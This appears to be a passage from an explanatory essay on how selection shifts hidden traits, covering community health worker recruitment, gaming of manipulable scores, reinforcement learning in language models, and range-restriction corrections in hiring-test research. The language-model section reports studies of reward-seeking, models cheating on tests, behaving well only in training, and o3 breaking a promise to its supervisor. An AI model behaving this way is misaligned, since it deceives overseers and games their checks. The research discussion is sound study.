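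The researchers measured the skills and motives of all 1,585 interviewees. Those who had seen the career posters had better examination results, and 25% of them hoped for a higher post in the health service, compared with 19% in the other districts. The researchers measured *prosociality*, or concern for others, by combining a question about staying in the community with a choice of pictures showing how far a person's interests overlapped with the community's. Prosociality was lower on average in the career districts, as officials had feared, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

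Local panels chose two applicants for each health post. The next table compares their choices with a typical random draw of two applicants per post.

| | Career posters, random draw | Career posters, panel's choice | Community posters, random draw | Community posters, panel's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination score | 24.9 | 27.2 | 23.1 | 25.6 |
| Hoping for a higher post | 27% | 36% | 19% | 25% |
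| Prosociality | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.55 |

The panels raised examination scores by similar amounts in both sets of districts, but they raised prosociality by 0.09 in the career districts and only 0.01 in the others, which closed the gap between the two pools. A deliberate preference for prosocial candidates is unlikely to explain the difference, because the estimated weight the panels gave to prosociality was, if anything, smaller in the career districts.

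Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to who applies. In their model, ability and prosociality are unrelated in the general population. Very able people have better-paid alternatives and apply only if they care a lot about helping, so the most able applicants are highly prosocial under either poster. Career prospects mainly attract less prosocial people who are also less able, and a panel that picks the most able candidates passes over them. A forecast based only on the community districts would have missed this, because selecting for skill there hardly changed prosociality. The effect is small, about a ninth of a standard deviation, and the data are not precise enough to confirm the pattern at each level of skill.

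Over 18 months, health workers recruited with career posters made 94 more household visits each than the others, who averaged 319. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at the health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower. Workers reported their own visits by text message, but clinic records and a household survey are independent of those reports.

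To see how much of the gap in visits their measurements could explain, the researchers found the recorded traits that best predicted visits in the community districts and used them to forecast visits in the career districts. The forecast gap was 44 visits, and the actual gap, before adjusting for differences between areas, was 101. They attribute the remaining 56% to traits they had not measured. If they are right, the government could not have obtained the same workforce by using the recorded traits to choose differently among people who answered the community posters.

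Alternatively, recruits from the community districts may have been discouraged when they discovered that they had joined a career service. This is unlikely, because the gap in visits stayed at 30 to 34 in each of the three half-years and similar shares of both groups dropped out. Ashraf and colleagues accept that it would be hard to rule out a lasting loss of motivation that never led anyone to resign.

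### When agents can raise X themselves

Even if the same people apply and their Y stays the same, a selection rule can change the relationship between X and Y by giving people a reason to raise X. Borrowers open and close accounts to improve their credit scores, and website owners add popular search terms to their pages. Some people are usually better at this than others, or more willing to try, so selecting on X also selects for the ability and willingness to game it. If everyone raised X by the same amount, their ranking would not change.

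Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this with a reward that rises in a straight line with X. Let β be the reward for each extra unit of X. An agent's measured variable is then

X = Y + m · β · γ.

Y is the value that X would have if nobody had a reason to manipulate it. *Gaming ability*, γ, differs between agents, and m measures how easy X is to manipulate in general. The formula resembles the earlier one for a measurement with error, except that the size of this error depends on the rule. If Y and γ are uncorrelated, the regression slope of Y on X is

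Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + m² · β² · Var(γ)),

so the more heavily the reward depends on X, the less X reveals about Y.

Suppose m and both variances equal 1, and a search engine is designed to make each site's ranking score as close as possible to its true relevance, Y. Nobody games X before the engine uses it, so the slope is 1 and the engine sets β to 1. Website owners then game X, and the slope in the new data falls to 0.5. If the engine lowers β to 0.5, gaming declines and the slope rises to 0.8. With repeated updates, β settles at 0.68, where it equals the slope in the data it produces.

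| Reward per unit of X, β | Slope of Y on X in the resulting data | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The most accurate rule is flatter still, with β = 0.59. The data it produces have a slope of 0.74, so a statistician using only those data would recommend a larger β. Acting on that advice would increase both gaming and error. Frankel and Kartik prove that in their model the best rule always gives X less weight than the self-consistent rule does. Reducing β slightly below its self-consistent value makes the data noticeably more informative and barely worsens the fit, because that value already fits the current data best.

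Gaming ability is also a hidden attribute, and the strength of the rule affects how far selection moves it. If Y and γ are normally distributed and β is 1, the top tenth of sites by X average 1.24 standard deviations above the mean in both relevance and gaming ability. If β is 0.59, they average 1.51 above the mean in relevance and 0.89 in gaming ability.

A flatter rule requires a decision-maker who can commit to it. A single bank that gave credit scores less weight than current data justified would lose out to competitors that used them fully, so competition tends to produce the self-consistent rule. Flattening also has no informational benefit when agents with higher Y find it easier to raise X and their choices fully reveal Y, because an employer can then infer each person's Y from their X, however much effort went into raising it.

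Some ways of raising X are also worth encouraging. Drivers who want lower insurance premiums may drive more carefully, which prevents accidents as well as improving their records. *Data and Incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2020) models this kind of effort when insurers also use data on similar people. If drivers are grouped by a lasting trait, such as a taste for extreme sports, the insurer learns about each one from the others' accidents. Each driver's own record then matters less, so drivers have less reason to take care. If the group shares only circumstances, such as the same dangerous road to work, the others' accidents help the insurer allow for bad luck. This makes each driver's own record more informative, and drivers take more care. Taking care is equally hard for all drivers in this model, so the insurer can work out how much care to expect and subtract its effect. Giving their records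 less weight would therefore cause more accidents without making the records more informative.

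## Does reinforcement learning select hidden traits in language models?

Reinforcement learning reweights the answers a language model might give. The reward is X, and Y can be any trait of an answer, such as its length or whether it flatters the user. To cover many prompts at once, we can treat each training step as a round of selection on a population of prompt-answer pairs. Each pair's share of the population is the frequency of the prompt times the probability that the model gives that answer to it.

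This population is simpler than a pool of job applicants. No new text can enter it, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. A text also never changes, so a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it. The transmission term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and average Y changes by exactly Cov(w, Y) at each step.

Soubki and colleagues derived the equation for this setting. They call a change in a trait *trait hitchhiking* if the reward does not explicitly target that trait. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward, because a trait can hitchhike even if the reward measures exactly what the developer wants.

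Real training, unlike an ideal tilt, can give different weights to answers that earn the same reward. A hidden trait can therefore shift because it covaries with the weight, even if it doesn't covary with the reward.

### Three experiments on hitchhiking

The simplest experiment by Soubki and colleagues was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a quality that determined its chance of reward. It also had a liability, a number correlated with its quality, and it had the trait if that number exceeded a threshold, as in Falconer's model of disease. The reward did not depend on the trait, so average reward followed the same path whatever the correlation. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread if its correlation with quality was positive and declined if it was negative.

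The simulation has only 8,192 prompt–action pairs, but a real language model has too many possible answers to list, so the researchers also tested estimating the covariance from samples. With at least 64 samples per step, the estimated total change ended within about half a percentage point of the true value. With fewer samples, the error reached 2.4 points.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options, each accompanied by a hint such as "My guess is B." Only correct answers earned a reward. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Replies were limited to 16 tokens, which left the model little room to work through the arithmetic.

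A model that can't do the sum does better by following hints if they are right more often than a random guess. The table assumes that the model initially chooses all four options equally often. The last column gives the researchers' measurements after 100 updates.

| Training hints that were right | Chance of reward if the answer follows the hint | Chance of reward otherwise | Covariance of following with reward | Effect of wrong hints after training |
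|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | −0.04 | Near 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | Near 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 0.06 | Near 1 |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | 0.13 | Near 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | 0.16 | Near 1 |

To measure the effect of wrong hints, the researchers showed each model 512 new questions, once with each of two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint recommended it than when the hint recommended the other wrong option. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The sum of the estimated covariances was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

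The starting covariances in the table explain where the dividing line falls, although the negative covariance at 10% did not make the model noticeably avoid hints. Copying a correct hint made the answer right, whereas the colour of Sober's balls only accompanied success. Training therefore selected *for* copying, even though copying was not an explicit part of the reward. In the simulation, by contrast, the trait had no effect on reward.

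The third experiment used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, each of which responds to some pattern in the text. Soubki and colleagues chose 15 of the 32,768 features at a middle layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with two billion parameters. Five had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers to school mathematics problems (about 0.26), five had the strongest negative correlations (about −0.38), and five had almost no correlation.

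Training normally changes how a network represents a text, which would add a transmission term. The researchers prevented this by training only the later layers, so a given text always produced the same activity in the features they measured. They trained the model for 20 steps in three separate runs. The changes calculated from the covariance correlated at 0.98 with the changes measured in fresh samples, with a slope of 1.02.

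This agreement is less impressive as a prediction than it sounds, because the researchers needed an answer's probability both before and after the update to calculate its weight w. They could therefore compute the covariance only after the change had happened. Since Cov(w, Y) equals the change by definition, a correlation of 0.98 mainly confirms that they took enough samples and calculated the probabilities correctly. They describe the method as accounting rather than forecasting.

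The starting correlations roughly predicted how the features would change. Features that went with correct answers generally became more active, those that went with wrong answers became less active, and neutral ones stayed near their original levels overall. But the changes levelled off after three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving. Extending the first steps in a straight line would therefore have overestimated the total change. The ten correlated features were the most extreme of thousands, so the predictions may be less reliable for ordinary ones.

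### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It lets researchers measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which they had mostly debated qualitatively. The team tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

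These researchers worry most about *reward-seeking*, a strategy in which a model predicts what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward, and does that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that is trying to help. It may behave very differently when the grader is mistaken or absent.

An earlier toy model, in the blog post *Physics of RL*, shows how variety could help reward-seeking to spread. Suppose a share p of the answers in some environment come from reward-seeking reasoning and earn R on average. The rest come from local skills, habits that work in that environment only, and earn L on average. Then

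average reward = p · R + (1 − p) · L.

Training adjusts the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p / (1 − p)), to raise average reward. The slope of average reward with respect to these log-odds is p(1 − p)(R − L), which is also the covariance between reward-seeking and reward. If R is higher than L, reward-seeking becomes more common. But if p is tiny, so is the covariance, because reward-seeking rarely occurs and training has little to reinforce. Meanwhile, the local skills improve with practice and may come to earn as much reward.

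In a simplified calculation, the local skills win easily if reward-seeking is rare enough at the start. Let p be the share of answers that are reward-seeking. While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate proportional to the gap R − L. Suppose the rate equals the gap, and the gap starts at 0.2 and closes steadily over 100 units of training. Then 1/p falls by 10 in total. If one answer in 1,000 was reward-seeking at the start, one in 990 is by the end.

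Now suppose there are 100 environments, each with as much training as before. Local skills learned in one are useless in the others, but reward-seeking carries over completely. All 100 environments therefore push p up, and 1/p falls 100 times as fast. Reward-seeking takes over because 1/p approaches its minimum of 1 at about the time the local skills would have caught up. If only one answer in 10,000 had been reward-seeking at the start, about 1,000 environments would have been needed for this to happen. Simulations in *Physics of RL* follow this pattern. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the number of environments needed rises in nearly a straight line as the starting frequency of reward-seeking decreases.

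If the total amount of training is fixed, each environment gets less training. Local skills then improve more slowly and the gap lasts longer, which still favours reward-seeking. This advantage is limited because 1/p can't fall by more than the starting gap times the length of training.

The conclusion depends on reward-seeking starting out as the better strategy or improving faster, and on it carrying over to new environments at least as well as local skills do. The post also assumes that every answer is either reward-seeking or not, that the two kinds of skill don't help each other, and that effects from different environments simply add up. It acknowledges that these simplifications are unrealistic and suggests measuring the quantities in small, purpose-built models. Varied training environments would also favour other skills that carry over widely, such as arithmetic.

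### How starting traits become entrenched

In the toy model of reward-seeking, one strategy earned more than the other. A trait can also spread at the expense of another that earns exactly the same reward. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, demonstrated this with a model that chooses among three actions. Under the usual training rule, the push on an action's log-weight at each step is

η · π · (X − average X),

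where η is the size of the step and π is the action's current probability. A tilt would leave out π. The factor is there because training learns from the model's own samples, so an action that the model chooses more often gets reinforced more often.

Suppose a model can answer correctly in either of two styles, and at first uses style A three times as often as style B. The next table shows the result of applying this rule in very small steps until wrong answers have almost disappeared, and compares it with the result of a tilt.

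| Answer | Reward | Share at the start | Share after training | Share after a tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, style A | 1 | 30% | 95% | 74% |
| Right, style B | 1 | 10% | 4% | 25% |
| Wrong | 0 | 60% | 1% | 1% |

A tilt keeps the two styles in the ratio 3:1, but training raises it to 24:1. Style B first grows to about 12% and then shrinks to 4%, although it earns more than the average reward throughout. A trait can therefore fail to spread despite a positive covariance with reward, even if the reward never penalises it. The weight depends on how common an answer already is as well as on X, which breaks the condition that keeps m(x) fixed.

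Chance also affects the outcome, because real training samples a limited number of answers at each step. In Geodesic's simulations, two equally rewarded actions started with equal probabilities, but some runs ended up favouring one and some the other, depending on which the model happened to try first. This effect resembles genetic drift and was weaker with larger samples and smaller update steps.

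In another version, cheating earned a reward of 1, while an honest attempt earned 0.8 on average because the model could not do every task. If cheating was rare enough at the start, the model first learned to make honest attempts, then switched to cheating with enough further training. A good starting point can thus delay the spread of a trait that earns more reward, but not prevent it. When two traits earn the same reward, the more common one's advantage keeps growing.

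The last version replaced actions with motives. One motive led the model to do the task properly everywhere, and the other led it to do so only in training. Both earned the same reward, so whichever was more common at the start came to dominate, and the training results did not reveal which one it was. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that instruction-trained models are mostly well-intentioned when reinforcement learning begins. If so, entrenchment would help keep them that way, but this protection would fail if a bad motive earned even slightly more reward.

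Geodesic stresses that these models don't prove that language models behave the same way. The rule adjusts each answer's log-weight separately, which isn't possible in a language model. Geodesic cites one experiment, by Barzdukas and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning had similar effects on language models, but the researchers had first deliberately trained those models to act on a mixture of motives.

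### Does reward-seeking grow in practice?

A reward-seeking model and a helpful one can give the same answers, so counting good answers won't distinguish them. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the model writes down its motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what models believed about their grader and checked whether their behaviour changed to match.

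Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Training on documents avoids stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which a capable model may recognise as a test.

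In the main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
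| Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 16 | 78 |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A broader set of 14 coding tests, which used neutral choices such as quotation mark style, showed a similar upward trend over the run, though its strength varied by test. As a control, the researchers tested conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, with no grader involved. The differences in how the model responded to these parties changed comparatively little. So the late versions had not just become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general.

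*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, also describes tests on models with known leanings. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b were trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified which of the three each copy was trained to please. Another copy, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, followed the grader much more closely than the original model did. Its behavior differed by 86 percentage points between the two beliefs, compared with 33 for the original. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

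These checks support the measurement, but they don't establish why the trait grew in o3. Reward-seeking might have earned more reward than other strategies, as in the toy model. It might also have spread as a by-product of something else that training improved, such as the model's understanding of its own situation. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the rewards that reward-seeking answers and other answers earned during training. All the o3 versions also come from one run, so they amount to a single case, like one line of foxes.

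*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The project used the same method and found no comparable growth in reward-seeking. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces the trait, but it doesn't contradict the o3 result, because the two models differ in size, earlier training and reinforcement learning tasks.

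The toy models suggest possible reasons for the difference. Olmo's training may have been too uniform, the model may have started with too little reward-seeking for training to amplify, or it may have tried other strategies first. Researchers could test these explanations by varying one factor at a time and repeating each run, as Swallow and colleagues did with their lines of mice.

Olmo did develop another trait that nobody intended to reward, a tendency to remark in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that such remarks roughly doubled in frequency between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only by about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The remarks were very rare during pretraining (about 1%), became much more common when the model learned to imitate example answers, and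 almost disappeared when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then brought them back. Comparing the model only before and after training would have missed most of these changes.

### What happens when answers share parameters

A language model computes all its answers with the same parameters, so a training step that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, including answers to prompts that never came up in training. An answer's probability can therefore depend on the rewards given to quite different answers. This differs from breeding cattle, where adding one calf to a herd doesn't alter the other calves.

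We can write this as a covariance too. A basic training step changes the parameters in the directions that make each sampled answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. For a small step of size η,

shift in Y ≈ η · Cov(X, T),

where T is a property of each sampled answer, namely how fast average Y rises when a small change to the parameters makes that answer more likely. In a population of separate individuals, reinforcing one of them moves the average only towards its own Y. T is then just the distance of Y from its average, and the formula becomes the earlier rule for a weak tilt, β · Cov(X, Y). In a network, T also includes every side effect on other answers.

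T plays much the same role as a breeding value in animals. The poultry farmer's heavy birds had strong antibody responses but passed on weak ones, so predicting their offspring's Y from their own gave the wrong result. Similarly, Y can rise in a language model even if it is unrelated to reward among the sampled answers, provided that T covaries with reward.

In the experiment with arithmetic hints, for example, every hint in the test questions was wrong, so an answer that followed the hint could never have earned a reward there. If the population had consisted of separate answers to separate prompts, selection for correctness would have made such answers rarer or left their frequency unchanged. Instead, they became almost universal, because the model had learned to copy hints on other questions, where copying earned rewards. The Price equation still held on the test questions, since it uses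 the weights that the answers actually received, but the covariance between following the hint and reward on those questions would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

Side effects can also appear on unrelated tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations, which made up a small share of the training data. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, reward hacking and related behaviour. Training on health conversations alone improved results on unrelated tests of deception, and training without any health or science data improved results on health tests. In the formula, answers about health had a large T for honesty on other topics.

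Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two models whose harmful training affected their other behavior to very different extents. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, after which it also gave dangerous medical advice and praised Hitler. Researchers at Anthropic later trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This model then cheated on other graded tasks, but when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task. A trait may thus spread to everything a model does or only to situations that resemble the training, and no one can yet calculate T for a large model well enough to predict which.

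Some changes don't fit even this wider formula. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports tests of several reward schemes on Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, an older open model.

| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy on a mathematics test, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 24.6 |
| Particular wrong answers | 21.2 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 19.8 |
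| Nothing in particular (random) | 15.8 |

A random reward has no covariance with any trait on average, so the 15.8-point gain in accuracy must have come from some other part of the procedure or from chance. It may have come from the training algorithm's cap on how far a single step can change an answer's probability, if that cap favours answers the model already tends to give. Rewarding only wrong answers raised accuracy even more, although reward then covaries negatively with correctness. Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 7B did not show such gains from all these rewards, so the effect probably depends on habits that Qwen had acquired earlier.

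Evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning, like reweighting, works mostly on what is already there. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined whether training on checkable problems gives models new kinds of solution or mainly makes their existing good solutions more common. They argue that the starting model can constrain the search and may keep training from discovering entirely new solutions. How strong this constraint is depends on how likely a solution is at the start. A solution with a probability of one in a billion is technically present in the population, but the model will usually not sample it during training. If rewards for similar solutions first make it a thousand times as likely, through shared parameters, training may find it.

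### Does training select among agents?

Ordinary reinforcement learning alters a single network, so it selects only among that network's answers. People who write about AI risk sometimes say that training selects for schemers or reward-seekers, as if many candidate agents competed and the best scorers survived.

Redwood Research uses a more careful version of the claim, the *behavioural selection model*, in which *cognitive patterns* compete within one network. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes Redwood's definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences the AI's actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it, and its final influence also depends on how likely it was beforehand. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) adds that rewarding a behaviour reinforces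 the motive behind it at the expense of other motives, and that both the motive and the skill carry over to similar tasks.

Patterns in a model are harder to count than calves because several may contribute to one answer, so the reward for that answer doesn't belong to any one of them. Training can also change a pattern while making it more influential. For instance, a model's habit of checking its work might gradually become a habit of checking what the grader will look at. In the Price equation, that change belongs in the transmission term, which can't be assumed to be zero.

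A correlation between reward-seeking and reward is not enough to show that training selects for reward-seeking. The claim also requires evidence that reinforcing reward-seeking answers strengthens reward-seeking in other situations, and that no equally rewarded pattern was already stronger when training began. If two motives always produce the same answers in training, they earn the same reward, so which one prevails depends only on the model's starting point, chance or the structure of the network.

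Literal selection among agents does happen elsewhere, such as when developers train several versions of a model and release the one with the best score. Selection doesn't change the versions themselves, so the covariance formula applies directly, with the score as X and any untested trait as Y. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models another case, in which a *lineage* of deployed copies of an agent grows or shrinks over generations. The copies inherit a rule for trading off two objectives, and selection favours the rule that makes the lineage grow fastest in the long run. If a developer also retrains the agents between generations on what the successful copies did, their shared parameters change too, so selection among copies explains only part of the result.

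## Can the shift be estimated from data on those who were selected?

An employer can usually find out how well its employees work, but not how well the people it rejected would have worked. Colleges have grades only for the students they admitted, and lenders have repayment records only for the borrowers they accepted. To predict how much selection shifts Y, we need the relation between X and Y in the whole pool. An estimate of that relation from the selected group can be misleading, even when the group is large and the measurements are accurate.

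### How a cutoff weakens a correlation

Suppose that X is an applicant's test score and Y is later job performance, and that a straight line with constant scatter relates the two. If we measure both in standard deviations of the applicant pool, then

Y = ρX + e,

where e has variance 1 − ρ² at every value of X. Selecting on X alone changes neither the line nor the scatter around it, but it narrows the spread of X. Let u be the standard deviation of X among those selected, divided by its standard deviation among all applicants. In the selected group, the variance of X is u², the covariance of X and Y is ρu², and the variance of Y is ρ²u² + 1 − ρ². Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation in the selected group:

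r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

If an employer hires applicants who score above a cutoff t on a standard normal X, the variance of X among those hired is u² = 1 − i(i − t) times its variance among applicants, where i is the selection intensity. Hiring the top 20% gives t = 0.84 and i = 1.40, so u² is 0.22 and u is 0.47. A correlation of 0.50 between X and another attribute among applicants then becomes 0.26 among those hired.

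| Share kept | Spread of X left, u | Variance of Y left | Correlation left, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

The people hired all have high scores, so differences in score account for little of the variation in their performance. Everything else that affects performance varies as much as before.

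Karl Pearson published general versions of these formulas in 1903, in a paper on how natural selection changes the correlations between organs. He proved them for normal distributions but later remarked, in a footnote quoted in Aitken's *A further note on multivariate selection* (1936), that they are "true far beyond the range of the Gaussian distribution". In 1943 D. N. Lawley showed that they hold whenever the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter. The table also assumes that X is normal, because the cutoff formula for u depends on it.

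### Working backwards

Solving for ρ gives the standard correction for *range restriction*, the narrowing of X by selection. With U = 1/u,

ρ = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²).

A firm that finds a correlation of 0.26 among its employees, and knows that applicants' scores are 2.14 times as spread out as employees' scores, can recover the original correlation of 0.50 among applicants.

The correction relies on all three assumptions. If performance scatters more widely among low scorers, the correlation in the whole pool is weaker than the formula indicates. If managers also consider something besides the score, the line among the people they hire may differ from the line among applicants. And if the line bends below the cutoff, the bend won't appear in data on the selected group. For example, the seedling grower who keeps only medium and tall plants sees three fruits on each medium plant and one on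 each tall plant. Extending that line gives short plants five fruits each, although they bear none. The grower would conclude that selection had lowered the average from 3 fruits to 2, when it had raised it from 1.33 to 2.

The straight-line rule can be used without the corrected correlation, because under these assumptions the regression slope is the same among employees as among applicants. But the slope is harder to estimate from employees because their range of X is narrower. After a cutoff at the top 20%, an equally precise estimate requires about four and a half times as many employees as unselected applicants.

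### The dispute over hiring tests

Psychologists call the correlation between a hiring measure and job performance its *validity*. For decades the standard figure for tests of general cognitive ability was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this figure was much too high.

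The figure came from Hunter's analysis of studies of a test battery developed by the US Employment Service. The average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings in jobs of medium complexity was 0.28. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, so Hunter corrected for noise in the ratings, which raised the correlation to 0.36. The correction for range restriction then raised it to 0.51.

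That last step needed the spread of scores among applicants, which Hunter didn't have. Hunter instead pooled employees from all the jobs and found that their scores were about 50% more spread out than those within a typical study. But the employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone. If they had selected on some other measure Z, the spread of test scores would have narrowed only to the extent that the test correlates with Z. The earlier formula for the variance of Y applies here, with the test score in place of Y:

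u_X² = 1 − r_XZ² · (1 − u_Z²).

The highest correlations between different hiring methods that Sackett and colleagues could find were about 0.5. At that value, even the strictest cutoff on Z can't reduce the spread of test scores below 87% (√0.75) of its original value. Hunter's figure implies a reduction to 67%, which would have required employers to hire roughly the top 5% on a measure that correlates at 0.8 with the test.

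Sackett and colleagues found similar problems in other *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many studies. Researchers often took their correction from the few studies in which employers had used the test to select applicants, then applied it to studies of existing employees as well. In one European meta-analysis of cognitive tests, corrections raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of its studies had tested existing employees. Some corrections also assumed that employers chose people by test score alone, which can be far from true of selection in practice. For example, 174 American colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average. If they had considered only SAT admission test scores, that rate would imply a U of 1.54, but the actual U was 1.2.

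The researchers' rule was to make no correction unless they had a sound estimate of the restriction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new estimates.

| Hiring method | Validity in the 1998 review | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
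| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

For a firm that hires the top 20% by cognitive test, the revision cuts the predicted gain in average performance from 0.71 standard deviations to 0.43. Part of this drop comes from no longer correcting for range restriction, which lowers the estimated correlation between test scores and performance from 0.51 to 0.36. The rest comes mainly from including other studies and jobs of every level of complexity.

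In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) object that the new estimates replace data with an assumption. The test's manual reports the spread of scores in every study, and Hunter had used those figures. They consider a deliberately conservative estimate biased. They prefer a method that assumes selection acted on ability itself rather than on the imperfect test score, which implies more severe range restriction. For technicians and other skilled workers, this method raises an observed correlation of 0.26 to 0.66, while the older correction raises it to 0.49. Both corrected correlations also allow for noise in the ratings.

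Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the claim that severe restriction is rare. They think a test could plausibly correlate at 0.9 with the overall suitability on which employers actually select, and that hiring 30% or fewer of applicants is not extreme. With a correlation of 0.9 and 30% of applicants hired, the formula above gives a spread of 64%, close to Hunter's figure. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues reply that such cases exist but are unlikely to make up most studies, and that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information is available.

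The best evidence on this point comes from the spread of scores. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues repeated Hunter's calculation on a newer, similarly large set of studies of the same battery. They also reduced the pooled spread by 10%, because people who apply for the same job vary less than the workforce as a whole. The estimated spread among applicants was only 6% wider than among employees. When they made the same adjustment to another team's reanalysis of the older studies, the difference was about 16%. The next table applies each figure to Hunter's starting value of 0.36.

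| Spread of applicants' scores compared with employees' | Source of the estimate | Resulting validity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% wider | Hunter | 0.50 |
| 16% wider | Reanalysis of the older studies | 0.41 |
| 6% wider | Newer studies | 0.38 |
| The same | No correction | 0.36 |

So Hunter's correction was probably much too large, and making no correction is a smaller error in the other direction. Sackett and colleagues also cite a 1984 meta-analysis in which cognitive tests had an average observed validity of 0.34 among existing employees, but only 0.26 where employers had used the test to select applicants. We would expect this difference if range restriction is more severe when employers select directly on the test.

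The ranking of the methods is less certain. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, point out that the ranking compares some validities corrected for range restriction with others that aren't, so a gap between two methods may reflect how the data were treated. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, dispute this and other criticisms, and argue that most of them are unrelated to the principle of conservative estimation.

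More recent data give even lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* combines 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and finds an average correlation of 0.16 between cognitive ability and job performance. Correcting for noisy ratings, and for range restriction where employers had selected applicants, raises the correlation only to 0.22.

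In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) examined 649 validity estimates from four periods and found that applicants for the same kind of job have become more alike in their test scores. They attribute this to rising education, because degree requirements sort people by ability before they apply. They find so little range restriction among employees, compared with today's applicants, that about three quarters of corrections for it are minimal. But a test's validity depends on the population, so if an employer dropped its degree requirement and drew a more varied pool, the test might predict performance better.

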